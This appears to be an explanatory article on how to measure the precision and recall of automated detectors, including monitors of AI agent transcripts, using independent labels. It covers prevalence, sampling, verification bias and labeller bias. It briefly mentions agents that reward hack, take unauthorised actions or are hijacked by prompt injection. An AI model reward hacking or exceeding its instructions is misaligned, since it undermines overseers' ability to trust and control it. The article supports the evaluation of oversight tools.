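# Measuring the precision of automated detectors with independent labels, and how labeller instructions bias the result

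## What precision and false-alarm rates measure

An automated detector searches a stream of items and marks some of them as cases of something. For example, hospital software marks heart rhythms that look like atrial fibrillation, and a social network's classifier marks posts that look like harassment. Companies that run AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools) use detectors to search the agents' transcripts for unauthorised actions. Each mark is called a flag, and a detector that runs continuously is called a monitor.

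Some of the items a detector flags are not real cases. To learn how many, people or other models read a set of flagged items and independently decide whether each one is a real case. The share that are real cases is the detector's precision, the number most people want when they ask whether to trust an alarm. Precision depends on both the detector and how common real cases are among the items it checks. If real cases are rarer, that alone can lower a detector's precision from 98% to 4%. The measured value also depends on the people who check the flags, including what their instructions lead them to expect.

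### The two-by-two table

The usual rates all come from four counts of items, one for each combination of whether the detector flagged the item and whether the reference label marks it as a real case. The reference label is the one that whoever scores the detector treats as the truth.

| | Reference label: real case | Reference label: not a case |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | true flag (a) | false flag (b) |
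| **Not flagged** | missed case (c) | correctly left alone (d) |

Medical researchers use their own terms for the parts of this table. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a standard for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, calls the test under evaluation the index test and the disease it should detect the target condition. The reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present, and the term "gold standard" is reserved for one without errors. Errors in the reference label distort every rate below and need a separate statistical correction. Item 23 of the STARD checklist is the cross-tabulation, and a reader can calculate any of the rates from its four counts.

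For agent transcripts, the reference standard is typically a judgement by labellers, who may be people or models. A labeller reads the transcript, applies a written definition of a case and assigns a label. Often two or more labellers judge the same transcript separately, and disagreements are settled by adjudication, for example by a third reader or by discussion until the labellers agree. The true label in the table therefore depends on the readers, their instructions and the rule for resolving disputes, and a different procedure can give the same transcript the opposite label. For this reason, studies that follow reporting guidelines for medical AI should state the number and qualifications of the annotators and how much they varied, as *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental imaging studies, points out.

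### The rates and their denominators

*Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) discusses tornado predictions that Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published in 1884. Over three months, Finley predicted a tornado 100 times. He was right 28 times and wrong 72 times. He missed another 23 tornadoes and correctly predicted no tornado 2,680 times.

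| Rate | Share of what | Formula | Finley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (positive predictive value) | all flags | a / (a + b) | 28% |
| False-alarm share | all flags | b / (a + b) | 72% |
| False-positive rate | all non-cases | b / (b + d) | 2.6% |
| Specificity | all non-cases | d / (b + d) | 97.4% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | all real cases | a / (a + c) | 55% |
| Prevalence | all items | (a + c) / (a + b + c + d) | 1.8% |

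Finley's 72 false alarms make up 72% of his warnings and 2.6% of the occasions without a tornado. Someone deciding whether to take shelter after a warning needs the 72%. The 2.6% measures how often he issued a warning when no tornado occurred.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, doesn't help with either question. Finley's was over 96%, but a critic soon pointed out that he would have scored 98.2% by never predicting a tornado. A detector can also have real skill even when most of its flags are wrong. Most of Finley's tornado warnings were wrong, but Ebert and Milne calculate that he got about 15 times as many tornadoes right as he would have by chance.

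The rates also differ in how much labelling they require. Precision depends on just the top row of the table, so a team can estimate it by labelling only the flagged items. Recall and the false-positive rate also require labels for items the detector passed over. These are usually far more numerous, so choosing which ones to sample is a problem in itself.

### Two meanings of "false-alarm rate"

People use "false-alarm rate" for both the false-alarm share and the false-positive rate. In Finley's table, the two differ by a factor of more than 27.

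Even careful authors confuse the false-alarm rate with the false-alarm ratio. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on US weather warnings, gave the "false alarm rate" of tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, meaning that about three warnings in four were wrong. The researchers later published a correction, *CORRIGENDUM: False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), because by the accepted definitions that figure is a false-alarm ratio, while a false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that drew a warning. They also surveyed the journals of the American Meteorological Society from 2001 to 2007 and found that 10 of the 26 articles using these terms used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. They advised stating how the number is calculated, since a "2% false-alarm rate" could otherwise mean 2% of alarms or 2% of non-events.

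### How precision follows from prevalence

Suppose a detector examines N items, a share p of which are real cases. It catches a share R of the real cases (its recall) and correctly leaves alone a share S of the rest (its specificity). Then it raises N × p × R true flags and N × (1 − p) × (1 − S) false ones. Precision is the true flags divided by all the flags, and N cancels:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)(1 − S))

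If 1% of 100,000 agent transcripts are bad, a detector with 90% recall and 98% specificity flags 900 of the 1,000 bad transcripts and 1,980 of the 99,000 good ones. Of its 2,880 flags, 900 are correct, a precision of 31%. The table shows the same detector's results on a balanced test set and on a population where 0.1% of transcripts are bad.

| Prevalence | Bad transcripts | True flags | False flags | Precision |
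|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |

Between the last two rows, the number of true flags falls sharply, while the number of false flags barely changes because nearly all transcripts are good in both.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a transcript is bad by recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.90 / 0.02 = 45. At 1% prevalence, the odds rise from 1:99 to 45:99, which again gives a precision of 31%. Half the flags are right at a prevalence of about 2.2%, where the odds before the flag are 1:45. When cases are rare, most flags can be right only if the false-positive rate is roughly as low as the prevalence, or lower.

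A detector's precision can't be calculated from its published false-positive rate without knowing the prevalence of what it detects. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in the user's place. The classifier blocks 0.4% of benign actions, measured on 10,000 real tool calls, and lets through 17% of dangerous ones, measured on 52 real examples. The 0.4% is a share of benign actions, not of blocks, so it doesn't mean that 249 blocks in 250 are justified. Precision also depends on how often dangerous actions reach the classifier, which the post doesn't report. The two rates would imply a precision of about 68% if one action in 100 were dangerous, and about 17% if one in 1,000 were.

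### Precision in the test set and precision in use

Test sets for detectors of misbehaving agents contain a much higher share of real cases than deployments are likely to. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' tool-call records. In the test sets that mixed good and bad records, between 16% and 86% of the samples were attacks or anomalies, and no evaluation varied that share. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for a detector of failed agent runs, but 144 of the 165 runs tested had failed, so a detector that flagged every run would have reached 0.87. The paper acknowledges this and warns that at realistic failure rates most of the flags would be false alarms.

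In principle, researchers can estimate precision in realistic use by measuring recall and specificity on any available test set, then putting a realistic prevalence into the formula. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of unethical agent behaviour, reports precision this way, at a stated base rate. Abbasi and colleagues did the same for one of their own detectors. It had looked respectable on the usual summary measure, scoring a random hijacked session higher than a random clean one 88% of the time. At a 2% attack rate, however, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

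Does the formula hold up outside a calculation? Usually nobody can check, since the false flags in a real deployment are exactly the items that nobody has identified as false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a case where they could. Their detector scanned stock-index futures prices for sudden jumps and took each jump as a sign that an official economic announcement had come out. The agencies' own calendars showed afterwards which detections were real. The detector had run on three pools of candidate dates:

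- On the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar every candidate was a real announcement, and none of the 126 detections was false.
- On the first Fridays of the month, when the US jobs report usually appears, 82% of candidates were real and 9.0% of detections were false.
- On business days 6 to 16 of each month, the window for inflation figures, 10.5% of candidates were real and 81.7% of detections were false.

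The measured precision in the last pool was 0.183. The formula gave 0.177, whereas carrying over the average precision of the first two pools would have given 0.955.

The fit is close partly because Huang and colleagues used each pool's own recall, which a team about to deploy a detector would not know. By their counts, recall was 90% on the Federal Reserve's calendar and about two thirds on the other pools. If the formula uses 90% instead, it predicts about 0.23 for the inflation window, which is less accurate but still much closer than 0.955. A bug also made the effect much larger. The detector compared two-minute price moves with a scale meant for one-second moves, so by their calculation it fired on 36% of ordinary windows. In a simulation with 2% prevalence, the faulty version had a precision of 0.053, while a version with the corrected time scale and a threshold that looked about as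 strict had a precision of 0.882.

The bug is still instructive because the meeting calendar hid it completely. When every item in a pool is a true case, a detector can't flag anything wrongly, so its precision is 100% however bad it is. Huang and colleagues conclude that validating a detector where cases are common gives almost no evidence about how it performs where they are rare. That seems right for precision alone.

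They also treat recall and the false-positive rate as carrying over from one pool to another, but both can change. Bossuyt and colleagues call it well established that the sensitivity and specificity of a clinical test vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. The same is true of agent monitors. Abbasi and colleagues ran one released monitor, with the same prompt and underlying model, on agent records from two benchmarks. It caught 87% of the attacks on the first and 88% on the second, but it flagged 31% of the harmless records on the first and 4% on the second. If 2% of records were attacks in both, its precision would be 0.054 on the first and 0.320 on the second. Some of the first benchmark's harmless records were "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks. A precision figure therefore needs a description of how common real cases were and what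 the non-cases looked like.

### Why a flag is not a finding

OpenAI runs a monitor over agents built on its Astra models. It reviews an agent's reasoning and actions, and can stop a conversation when the agent may have misread its instructions while handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, says, "A flag indicates that the agent's actions need review." A flag does not establish that the agent went against its instructions or that the user broke a policy. The monitor can miss problems and can flag legitimate work, and developers should treat the category on an alert as a concern to investigate. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* gives users the same message and asks them to compare the monitor's findings with what they had wanted the agent to do. A flag has a label only after someone makes that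 comparison, and neither document gives the monitor's precision.

The arithmetic supports this caution. In the example with 1% prevalence, a flag raises the chance that a transcript is bad from 1% to 31%. That is good reason to read the transcript, but the flag is still more likely to be wrong than right. At 0.1% prevalence, a company that counted every flag as an incident would report 2,088 incidents when there were 100, and would miss 10 of the real ones.

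## Choosing which items to label

The detector in the running example flagged 2,880 of 100,000 transcripts. In practice, nobody would know that 900 of those flags are right until labellers had read the flagged transcripts. Few teams can read all 100,000, so most read a sample, and how they draw it determines which rates they can estimate.

A team with time to label 900 of the 100,000 transcripts is better off drawing two samples, say 300 from the flagged transcripts and 600 from the rest, than drawing all 900 at random from the full set. A single random sample would contain, on average, about 26 flagged transcripts, 8 of them real cases, and about one real case that the detector missed. Eight out of 26 is compatible with a precision anywhere from 17% to 50%. The team would also spend nearly all its time reading good transcripts that the detector correctly left unflagged.

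| Items labelled | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all items | yes, but from few flags | yes, but from few cases | yes |
| Random sample of flags | yes | no | roughly, if cases are rare |
| Random samples of flags and of unflagged items | yes | yes, after weighting | yes, after weighting |

### Reading a sample of the flags

Suppose labellers read 300 flags and find 94 real cases, an estimated precision of 31%. This estimate applies to all the detector's flags only if each had the same chance of being selected. If the labellers had read the 300 latest flags, they would have estimated the precision of recent flags, and if they had read 300 that users complained about, the precision of contested ones.

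Another random 300 would give a slightly different count, so the estimate needs an interval. A good default is the one that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It contains every possible true precision that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, where the standard error is the one that true precision would imply. For a share p observed in n labels, with z = 1.96:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

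half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 94 out of 300, the Wilson interval is 26% to 37%, or between about 760 and 1,060 real cases among the 2,880 flags. The textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is almost the same here but is unreliable when p is near 0 or 1. If all 300 flags had been right, it would have had zero width, implying that a wrong flag was impossible, while the Wilson interval would have run from 98.7% to 100%.

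The width of the confidence interval around the precision estimate depends mostly on how many flags the labellers read and very little on how many the detector raised. Halving the width takes about four times as many labels.

### Reading the unflagged items

Recall is much harder to estimate. Suppose the labellers also read 600 of the 97,120 unflagged transcripts and find no bad ones. If a share m of the unflagged transcripts were bad, the chance of finding none in n labels would be (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for m gives a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n. This approximation is called the rule of three.

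With 600 labels the limit is 0.5%, or 486 of the 97,120 transcripts. The estimate from the flag sample is about 902 real cases among the flags, so recall could be as low as 902 / (902 + 486), or 65%. The rule gives a one-sided limit. Wilson's two-sided interval for the same result has an upper end of 0.64%, which would lower the minimum recall to 59%.

The detector in the example missed 100 transcripts. A random sample of 600 unflagged transcripts has a 54% chance of containing none of them, in which case the team would estimate recall at 100%. With one miss in the sample, the estimate drops to 85%, and with two, to 74%. The labellers would have to read about 9,700 unflagged transcripts to find ten misses on average. Reports of recall for a rare behaviour should therefore state the number of misses found as well as the number of labels.

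The false-positive rate is easier to estimate, even though its denominator also includes unflagged items. The sample of flagged transcripts implies about 1,978 false flags. There are 99,098 good transcripts if the detector missed nothing and 98,612 if it missed 486, so the rate is 2.0% either way.

### Verification bias

In medicine, the reference standard may be a biopsy or an operation, which doctors seldom order for a patient whose first test was negative. A study limited to patients with both results therefore includes too many who tested positive. This is called verification bias, and a team that labels every item its detector flags but only spot-checks the rest will have the same bias in its results.

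Suppose the team labels all 2,880 flags and a random 971 unflagged transcripts, one in every hundred. With average luck it gets these counts:

| | Real case | Not a case |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (all labelled) | 900 | 1,980 |
| Unflagged (1 in 100 labelled) | 1 | 970 |

Calculating directly from this table gives a recall of 900/901, or 99.9%, and a specificity of 970/2,950, or 33%. The true values are 90% and 98%. Only precision is correct, because it uses the top row alone.

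Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983, in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests when Disease Verification is Subject to Selection Bias*. It estimates the full table from the labelled items. The team calculates the share of real cases among labelled flags and among labelled unflagged items, then multiplies each share by the total number of flagged or unflagged items. Here, 1/971 of the 97,120 unflagged items gives 100 misses, and the remaining 97,020 are good transcripts. Recall is 900/1,000 and specificity is 97,020/99,000, which match the true values of 90% and 98%.

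The correction assumes that, within each row, the choice of items to label did not depend on whether they were real cases. People looking for misses often break this assumption because they read whatever looks suspicious. If a keyword search had picked the 971 unflagged transcripts and found 20 of the 100 misses, the same arithmetic would give an estimate of 2,000 misses and 31% recall. The search would have worked well for finding misses, but the resulting estimate would be useless. If the team recorded which transcripts matched the keywords, it can sample matching and non-matching transcripts separately and apply the correction within each group.

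### Weighting by stratum

Groups sampled separately are called strata, and the simplest pair is the flagged and unflagged items. If stratum h contains N_h of the N items, and k_h of its n_h labelled items are real cases, the estimated share of real cases overall is the sum over strata of (N_h/N) × (k_h/n_h). This weights each stratum by its size in the population, regardless of how many labels it received.

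This lets a team put extra labels where the detector is least reliable. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) checks two model judges against human labels on 400 outputs. Of these, 350 came from stratified random sampling and 50 were difficult cases on which the judges disagreed. In a separate random pool, the judges disagreed on 31.75% of outputs. At that rate, adding the 50 would raise disagreements to about 40% of the sample, so the benchmark down-weights disagreements to compensate. The paper says the oversampling therefore introduces no bias. That is true if the 50 are typical of all disagreements, but weighting can't correct for choosing the hardest cases within a stratum.

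Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, used strata to decide which flags to trust. They studied Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write the posts, and had a language model flag posts that disclosed personal information about an agent's owner. It flagged 9,601 of 44,588 posts and gave each flag a confidence rating. Two of the researchers then labelled 600 flagged posts:

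| Model's confidence | Flags | Labelled | Real disclosures | Precision | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,220 | 376 | 331 | 88.0% | 84% to 91% |
| Medium | 3,381 | 224 | 132 | 58.9% | 52% to 65% |
| Both, unweighted | 9,601 | 600 | 463 | 77.2% | |

Weighting by the number of flags gives 77.8%. The difference is small because the sample was already close to proportional. The gap between the strata matters more, and it led the researchers to keep only high-confidence flags in their main analysis.

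That choice lowered recall by more than one would expect from their headline error rates. They also labelled 361 posts that the model had not flagged, found 6 disclosures and reported a "false negative rate" of 1.7%. That figure is the share of unflagged posts that were disclosures, whereas a false-negative rate is the share of disclosures that the model missed. The false-negative rate can be calculated from the same labels. At a rate of 6 in 361, the 34,987 unflagged posts would contain about 580 disclosures, compared with roughly 7,470 among the flagged posts. Recall was therefore about 93% if all flags count, but about 68% if only high-confidence flags count, because the 1,990 or so real disclosures flagged at medium confidence then become misses. Luo and colleagues do use the 1.7% correctly in a simulation of labelling errors, as the chance that an unflagged post is really a disclosure.

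A similar labelling exercise would help with detectors that already produce a confidence score. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses several language models to review evaluation transcripts for cheating. Each reviewer scores its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections with an average of at least 5. Its description of the tool gives no precision against human labels, so a reader can't tell how many detections are real at 5 or how many would be at 8. Labelling a random sample of detections at each level would provide estimates of both.

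#### When a pooled figure conceals the strata

Precision can vary far more between categories than it did between Luo's two confidence levels. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson tested an expert ranking of security risks against public incident reports. Three language models sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 risk categories or marked them as out of scope. The estimated precision was 93% for prompt injection, where an attacker inserts instructions into a model's input, and 13% for weaknesses in vector stores and embeddings, so a single average would have been badly wrong for both.

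Splitting a sample into strata also leaves some of them with hardly any labels. One of the 20 categories had a single precision check. Its estimated precision was 33%, with a 90% interval from 3% to 78%, which is what a uniform prior gives after one false positive. Lambros and Wilson say the figure reflects how little they measured.

Their sample also had a larger gap. All 323 dedicated precision checks came from the 6,297 security incidents in vulnerability databases, and none came from the 342 incidents in a database of AI harms, which consists of news summaries. Weighting can't make up for a stratum with no checks, so their model assumes an average precision of 50% there and allows any value from 0 to 100%. This affects one of the study's most striking results, that misinformation ranks second by incidents but thirteenth in the expert vote, because its high incident rank depends on the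 AI harms database.

#### When one stratum dominates recall

In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) studied a public repository of rules that security teams use to detect attacks. When a rule raises too many false alarms, maintainers often add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising alerts in certain circumstances. The researchers wrote a program to find revisions that narrowed a rule this way, and it flagged 1,642 of 8,234.

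One of the researchers labelled 120 revisions, initially 60 flagged and 60 unflagged. After later fixes, the program flagged six more of them, making 66 flagged and 54 unflagged. The researcher could decide 58 of the flagged revisions and confirmed 48, a precision of 82.8% with a Wilson interval of 71% to 90%. This excludes the eight undecided flags. Including them, precision would be 73% if all eight were false and 85% if all were real.

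For recall, the researchers scaled up the misses in each of four unflagged strata:

| Program's verdict | Revisions | Decided labels | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the exclusions | 5,861 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite with no net change | 354 | 9 | 3 | 118 |
| Exclusions withdrawn | 304 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Wider coverage with a new exclusion | 73 | 5 | 1 | 15 |

With about 1,359 real cases among the flags and an estimated 133 misses, recall comes to 91.1%. But the first row has only 13 labels for 5,861 revisions, so each label represents about 450 revisions. The exact upper limit for 0 misses in 13 labels is 21% (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few labels). At that limit, the program would have missed about 1,200 more real cases, and recall would be about 50%.

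The real figure is probably much closer to 91%, since the program found no change to the exclusions in those revisions and there was little for it to miss. But that argument is based on how the program works, and 13 labels add little evidence for it. Dhananjeyan and U decline to give a single confidence interval for recall because it would imply more precision than their design supports, yet they still report 0.911 in the abstract. Moving some labels from the three small strata to the large one would have improved the estimate more than any other change.

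A small sample spread over many strata can still serve a narrower purpose than estimating precision in each stratum. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) evaluates tools that remove private details from prompts, and a model judge decides whether an agent's action leaked anything. The paper checks the judge on 120 of its 5,508 decisions, stratified by nine test conditions and by the judge's verdict. An even split would put fewer than seven labels in each combination, far too few to estimate the judge's precision by condition. The readers who labelled the sample agreed with the judge only moderately, and the paper presents its leak rates as the benchmark's scoring rather than as a measurement of disclosure. By contrast, *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a test of privacy detectors, needed only one overall figure from its audit of 400 automatically accepted documents. Weighting by stratum size gave 82.2%, with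 a 95% interval of 79.2% to 85.2%.

### Negatives that nobody labelled

A team can sometimes skip labelling when it knows, or believes, that a set of items contains no real cases. Every flag in the set is then a false alarm, and the share of items flagged is the false-positive rate.

Text written before ChatGPT's release is the best-known example. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of two commercial detectors of AI writing, Pangram and GPTZero, on 306 academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither detector flagged any of them. By the rule of three, each detector's false-positive rate on such text could still be as high as about 1%, so the test can't confirm a vendor's claim of a rate well below that. It can still reveal a high false-positive rate. A general-purpose language model used as a baseline flagged 46.7% of the same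 abstracts.

On 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Karr and colleagues rightly don't count these as false positives, since some of the researchers who wrote the abstracts may have used AI. The old abstracts do limit how many of the new flags can be false, on one condition. If the false-positive rate has stayed the same, false flags can't exceed that rate times the number of items, so the false-alarm share can't exceed the false-positive rate divided by the share of items flagged. With a false-positive rate of at most 1%, Pangram's precision on the recent abstracts would be at least 93% and GPTZero's at least 89%. (The running example confirms the formula: 2% divided by 2.88% is 69%, which puts precision at no less than 31%.)

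*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) reports a larger test of the same kind, using GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme from 2020 to 2025. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, but in the 2025 cycle it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. Each applicant submitted five essays, so a false-positive rate of 1% per essay would have wrongly flagged nearly 5% of applicants if the errors were independent. Even if 1% of applicants had been wrongly flagged in every cycle, they would make up less than 2% of those flagged in 2025.

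Both calculations depend on old text being representative of recent human writing. But old text is an easy kind of negative, because nobody in 2014 had polished a draft with a chatbot. Karr and colleagues had a language model rewrite the 2013 to 2015 abstracts to improve the prose, and Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts and GPTZero 38%. Those flags are false positives only if the definition of a case excludes AI editing, and pre-ChatGPT text can't be used to settle that.

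Agent transcripts have no comparable date before which misbehaviour was impossible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built a dataset called MALT to test monitors for behaviour such as reward hacking, where an agent exploits a task's scoring instead of doing the task. MALT contains 10,919 agent runs. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found 1,014 benign runs and 1,676 with some behaviour of interest. The other 8,229 are labelled "presumed benign" because METR had neither detected nor induced any such behaviour in them, but nobody had checked them thoroughly. Based on the reviewed runs, METR expects about 6% of the "presumed benign" labels to be wrong.

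An error rate of 6% would badly distort a measurement of false alarms, because about 494 of the 8,229 runs presumed benign would not be. Suppose a monitor catches 87% of such runs and flags 5% of benign ones, as METR's best monitor did on reward hacking. It would flag about 430 of the mislabelled runs and 387 benign ones. Its false-positive rate against the presumed labels would be 10%, twice the true value, and more than half of its apparent false alarms would be correct flags. METR avoided this problem by reporting monitor results only on the reviewed runs.

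Those runs can't give a realistic precision directly, because 62% of them show some behaviour of interest. METR found its natural examples through keyword searches, anomalous scores and automated classification, and produced many others by instructing models to misbehave. It warns that the label frequencies are not meaningful base rates. Recall measured on these runs likewise applies to the kinds of cases these methods yield. Assuming a prevalence of 1%, the monitor's two rates give a precision of about 15%.

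## Keeping labels independent of the detector

Random sampling makes the labelled flags representative of the rest, but it doesn't stop the detector's verdicts from influencing the labels. A labeller who can see that the detector flagged an item may go along with it. Some labels then repeat the detector's verdicts, which inflates the measured precision when those verdicts are wrong.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) defines the main biases that arise in medical research when labels depend on the detector. Incorporation bias arises when the test under evaluation is part of the reference standard. Review bias arises when the person applying the reference standard knows the test result. Even without these biases, the labeller and the detector can make the same mistakes because they share evidence or training.

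### When the verdict counts towards the label

Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect faults in a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The study counted a shunt as faulty if neurosurgeons decided to operate on it, but the surgeons had looked at the same scans before deciding. Pavlou and colleagues consider this reasonable because no independent standard existed, though it probably made the scans seem more accurate than they were.

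Labelling teams can create the same bias with a voting rule. Suppose three readers vote on each transcript. Each reader recognises 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly calls 10% of good ones bad, and their errors are independent. In the running example, where 31% of the 2,880 flags are right, the majority would judge about 930 flags, or 32%, to be right.

Now suppose the team saves money by using the detector's verdict as the third vote. Every flagged transcript then starts with one vote for "real" and needs only one more from the two readers. Under this rule, 1,267 flags would count as real, and the measured precision would rise to 44%. The same thing happens less visibly when a flag counts as real until somebody overturns it. Both rules can only raise measured precision, because the detector's verdict on a flag is always "real".

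### When the labeller can see the verdict

Review bias can raise or lower the measured precision. Suppose the labellers can't decide about 400 of the 2,880 flags, that 200 of those 400 are real, and that they judge all the others correctly. They would measure a precision of 38% if they trusted the detector and called all 400 real, but 24% if they distrusted it and called none of them real.

Pavlou and colleagues describe a less obvious effect, in which a positive test leads doctors to search the reference scan more carefully for disease. This closer reading may improve the precision estimate by uncovering real cases that a quick reading would miss. But if unflagged items get only a quick reading, labellers will overlook more of the cases the detector missed, and the estimate of its recall will be too high.

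### When labeller and detector make the same mistakes

Hiding the detector's verdict from the labeller doesn't make the labels independent if the labeller and the detector make mistakes on the same inputs. This is a particular risk when both are language models.

Suppose a model labeller recognises every bad transcript but also labels 1% of good ones bad, which is 990 of the 99,000 in the running example. If those errors are unrelated to the detector's, about 20 of them fall among the detector's 1,980 false flags, and the measured precision is 32%. If all 990 fall among the false flags, the measured precision is 66%. The labeller's overall error rate is the same in both cases, so a good score on a general test set doesn't show that a labeller is accurate on flagged transcripts.

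A labeller who sees only the evidence the detector sees can repeat its errors, just as one with the same training can. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, used a program that reads the first 250 characters of a chatbot answer and marks the answer as unfair if it favours one of two social groups. The program agreed with a human reader on 91% of answers that fit within that limit, but on only 70% of longer ones. A reader shown only the same 250 characters could not have detected this drop.

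Alam also rescored the results with a second program that used some of the same vocabulary and matching rules as the first. Alam warns that the two programs therefore have the same blind spots, and that their agreement doesn't make them independent.

A detector can look worse than it is when the labeller makes errors that the detector doesn't. Pavlou and colleagues cite a study of chest CT scans for COVID-19 that measured a specificity of 25%. The reference standard was a single PCR test, which can miss an early infection, so some apparent false alarms may have been real cases.

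### How much these flaws matter in medicine

*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) examined 184 studies of 218 tests to test whether studies with a given flaw reported better results than studies of the same test without it. It measured results by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is ad/bc in the notation of the two-by-two table and 441 for the detector in the running example. A *relative* diagnostic odds ratio of 1.3 means that studies with the flaw reported a ratio 1.3 times as high as studies without it.

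Pavlou and colleagues compare these results with those of a 2006 analysis of 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Design flaw | 1999 analysis | 2006 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing clear cases with healthy people | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) |
| Different reference standards for different patients | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| Test result included in the reference standard | not studied | 1.4 (0.7–2.8) |
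| No blinding | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) |
| Reference standard applied to only some patients | 1.0 (0.8–1.3) | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) |

The evidence for review bias is weak. Lijmer and colleagues found higher accuracy where the person reading the reference test knew the result of the test being evaluated, but their interval reaches 1.0, which would mean no effect. The later estimate is smaller and equally uncertain. The interval for incorporation bias runs from a substantial underestimate of accuracy to a large overestimate, partly because only about 5% of the 487 studies had that flaw. *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* (2004), a systematic review, had already called the evidence on review bias limited and the evidence on incorporation bias lacking.

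These ratios could still change measured precision substantially. If the whole effect were on the detector's false-positive rate, a ratio of 1.3 would raise measured precision from 31% to 37%, and the interval for incorporation bias would correspond to a range of 24% to 56%.

A flaw can also be harmful even when its ratio is close to 1. In the earlier example of verification bias, measured recall was too high and measured specificity far too low, but the diagnostic odds ratio stayed at 441 because the two errors cancelled out. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that such cancellation may explain why some flaws showed no significant effect.

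The clinical averages may also be too low for agent transcripts, because they include laboratory tests, which leave a reader little room for judgement. Deciding whether an agent exceeded its instructions is mostly a matter of judgement.

### Labels confirmed in one step

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) checked a set of agent detectors first with visible labels and then with hidden ones. Their agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that gave a wrong result 15% of the time. Simple rules then labelled each trace, the record of what the agent did. For example, one rule marked a trace as "verified" if the agent sent the calculator the same expression in two steps.

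In the first pass, one researcher reviewed 90 of 180 traces from a pilot run. The researcher chose the traces partly by their flags and could see the automatic labels. For 67 of the 90, the researcher confirmed every automatic label in one step instead of answering each question separately. Two other annotators later labelled 40 randomly chosen traces without seeing any earlier labels. The table shows how often each person agreed with the rules, excluding labels that could not be compared.

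| Automatic label | Reviewer who saw the labels | Blind annotator 1 | Blind annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 67 of 67 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Agent recovered from a wrong result | 19 of 19 | 17 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
| Wrong result mattered to the answer | 18 of 18 | 18 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Agent verified a result | 67 of 81 | 31 of 40 | 27 of 40 |

The first column is weaker evidence than it looks. All 67 agreements about the final answer were recorded when the reviewer confirmed a trace in one step. The 67 agreements about verification probably were too, since confirming a trace also meant accepting its verification label. If so, the reviewer gave a separate answer about verification only to disagree with the rule, and each recorded agreement just means that the reviewer did not object.

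Adeniji and colleagues also revised the recovery rule after the first round of review, then scored the new version on the same traces. Agreement on whether a wrong result mattered rose from 14 of 18 to 18 of 18. They rightly treat the second figure as an upper bound.

The reviewer saw the rule's labels but didn't accept them all. The verification flag was very poor despite 83% agreement, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.29. The reviewer found real verification in 6 traces. The rule flagged 4 of them and wrongly flagged another 12, so its precision was 25%, with a Wilson interval of 10% to 50%. All 12 false flags occurred because the rule counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop.

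The blind annotators did no better on verification, an unclear category that hiding the labels can't make easier to judge. Their kappas with the rule were 0.28 and −0.18, and their kappa with each other was 0.29.

#### The precision of one flag

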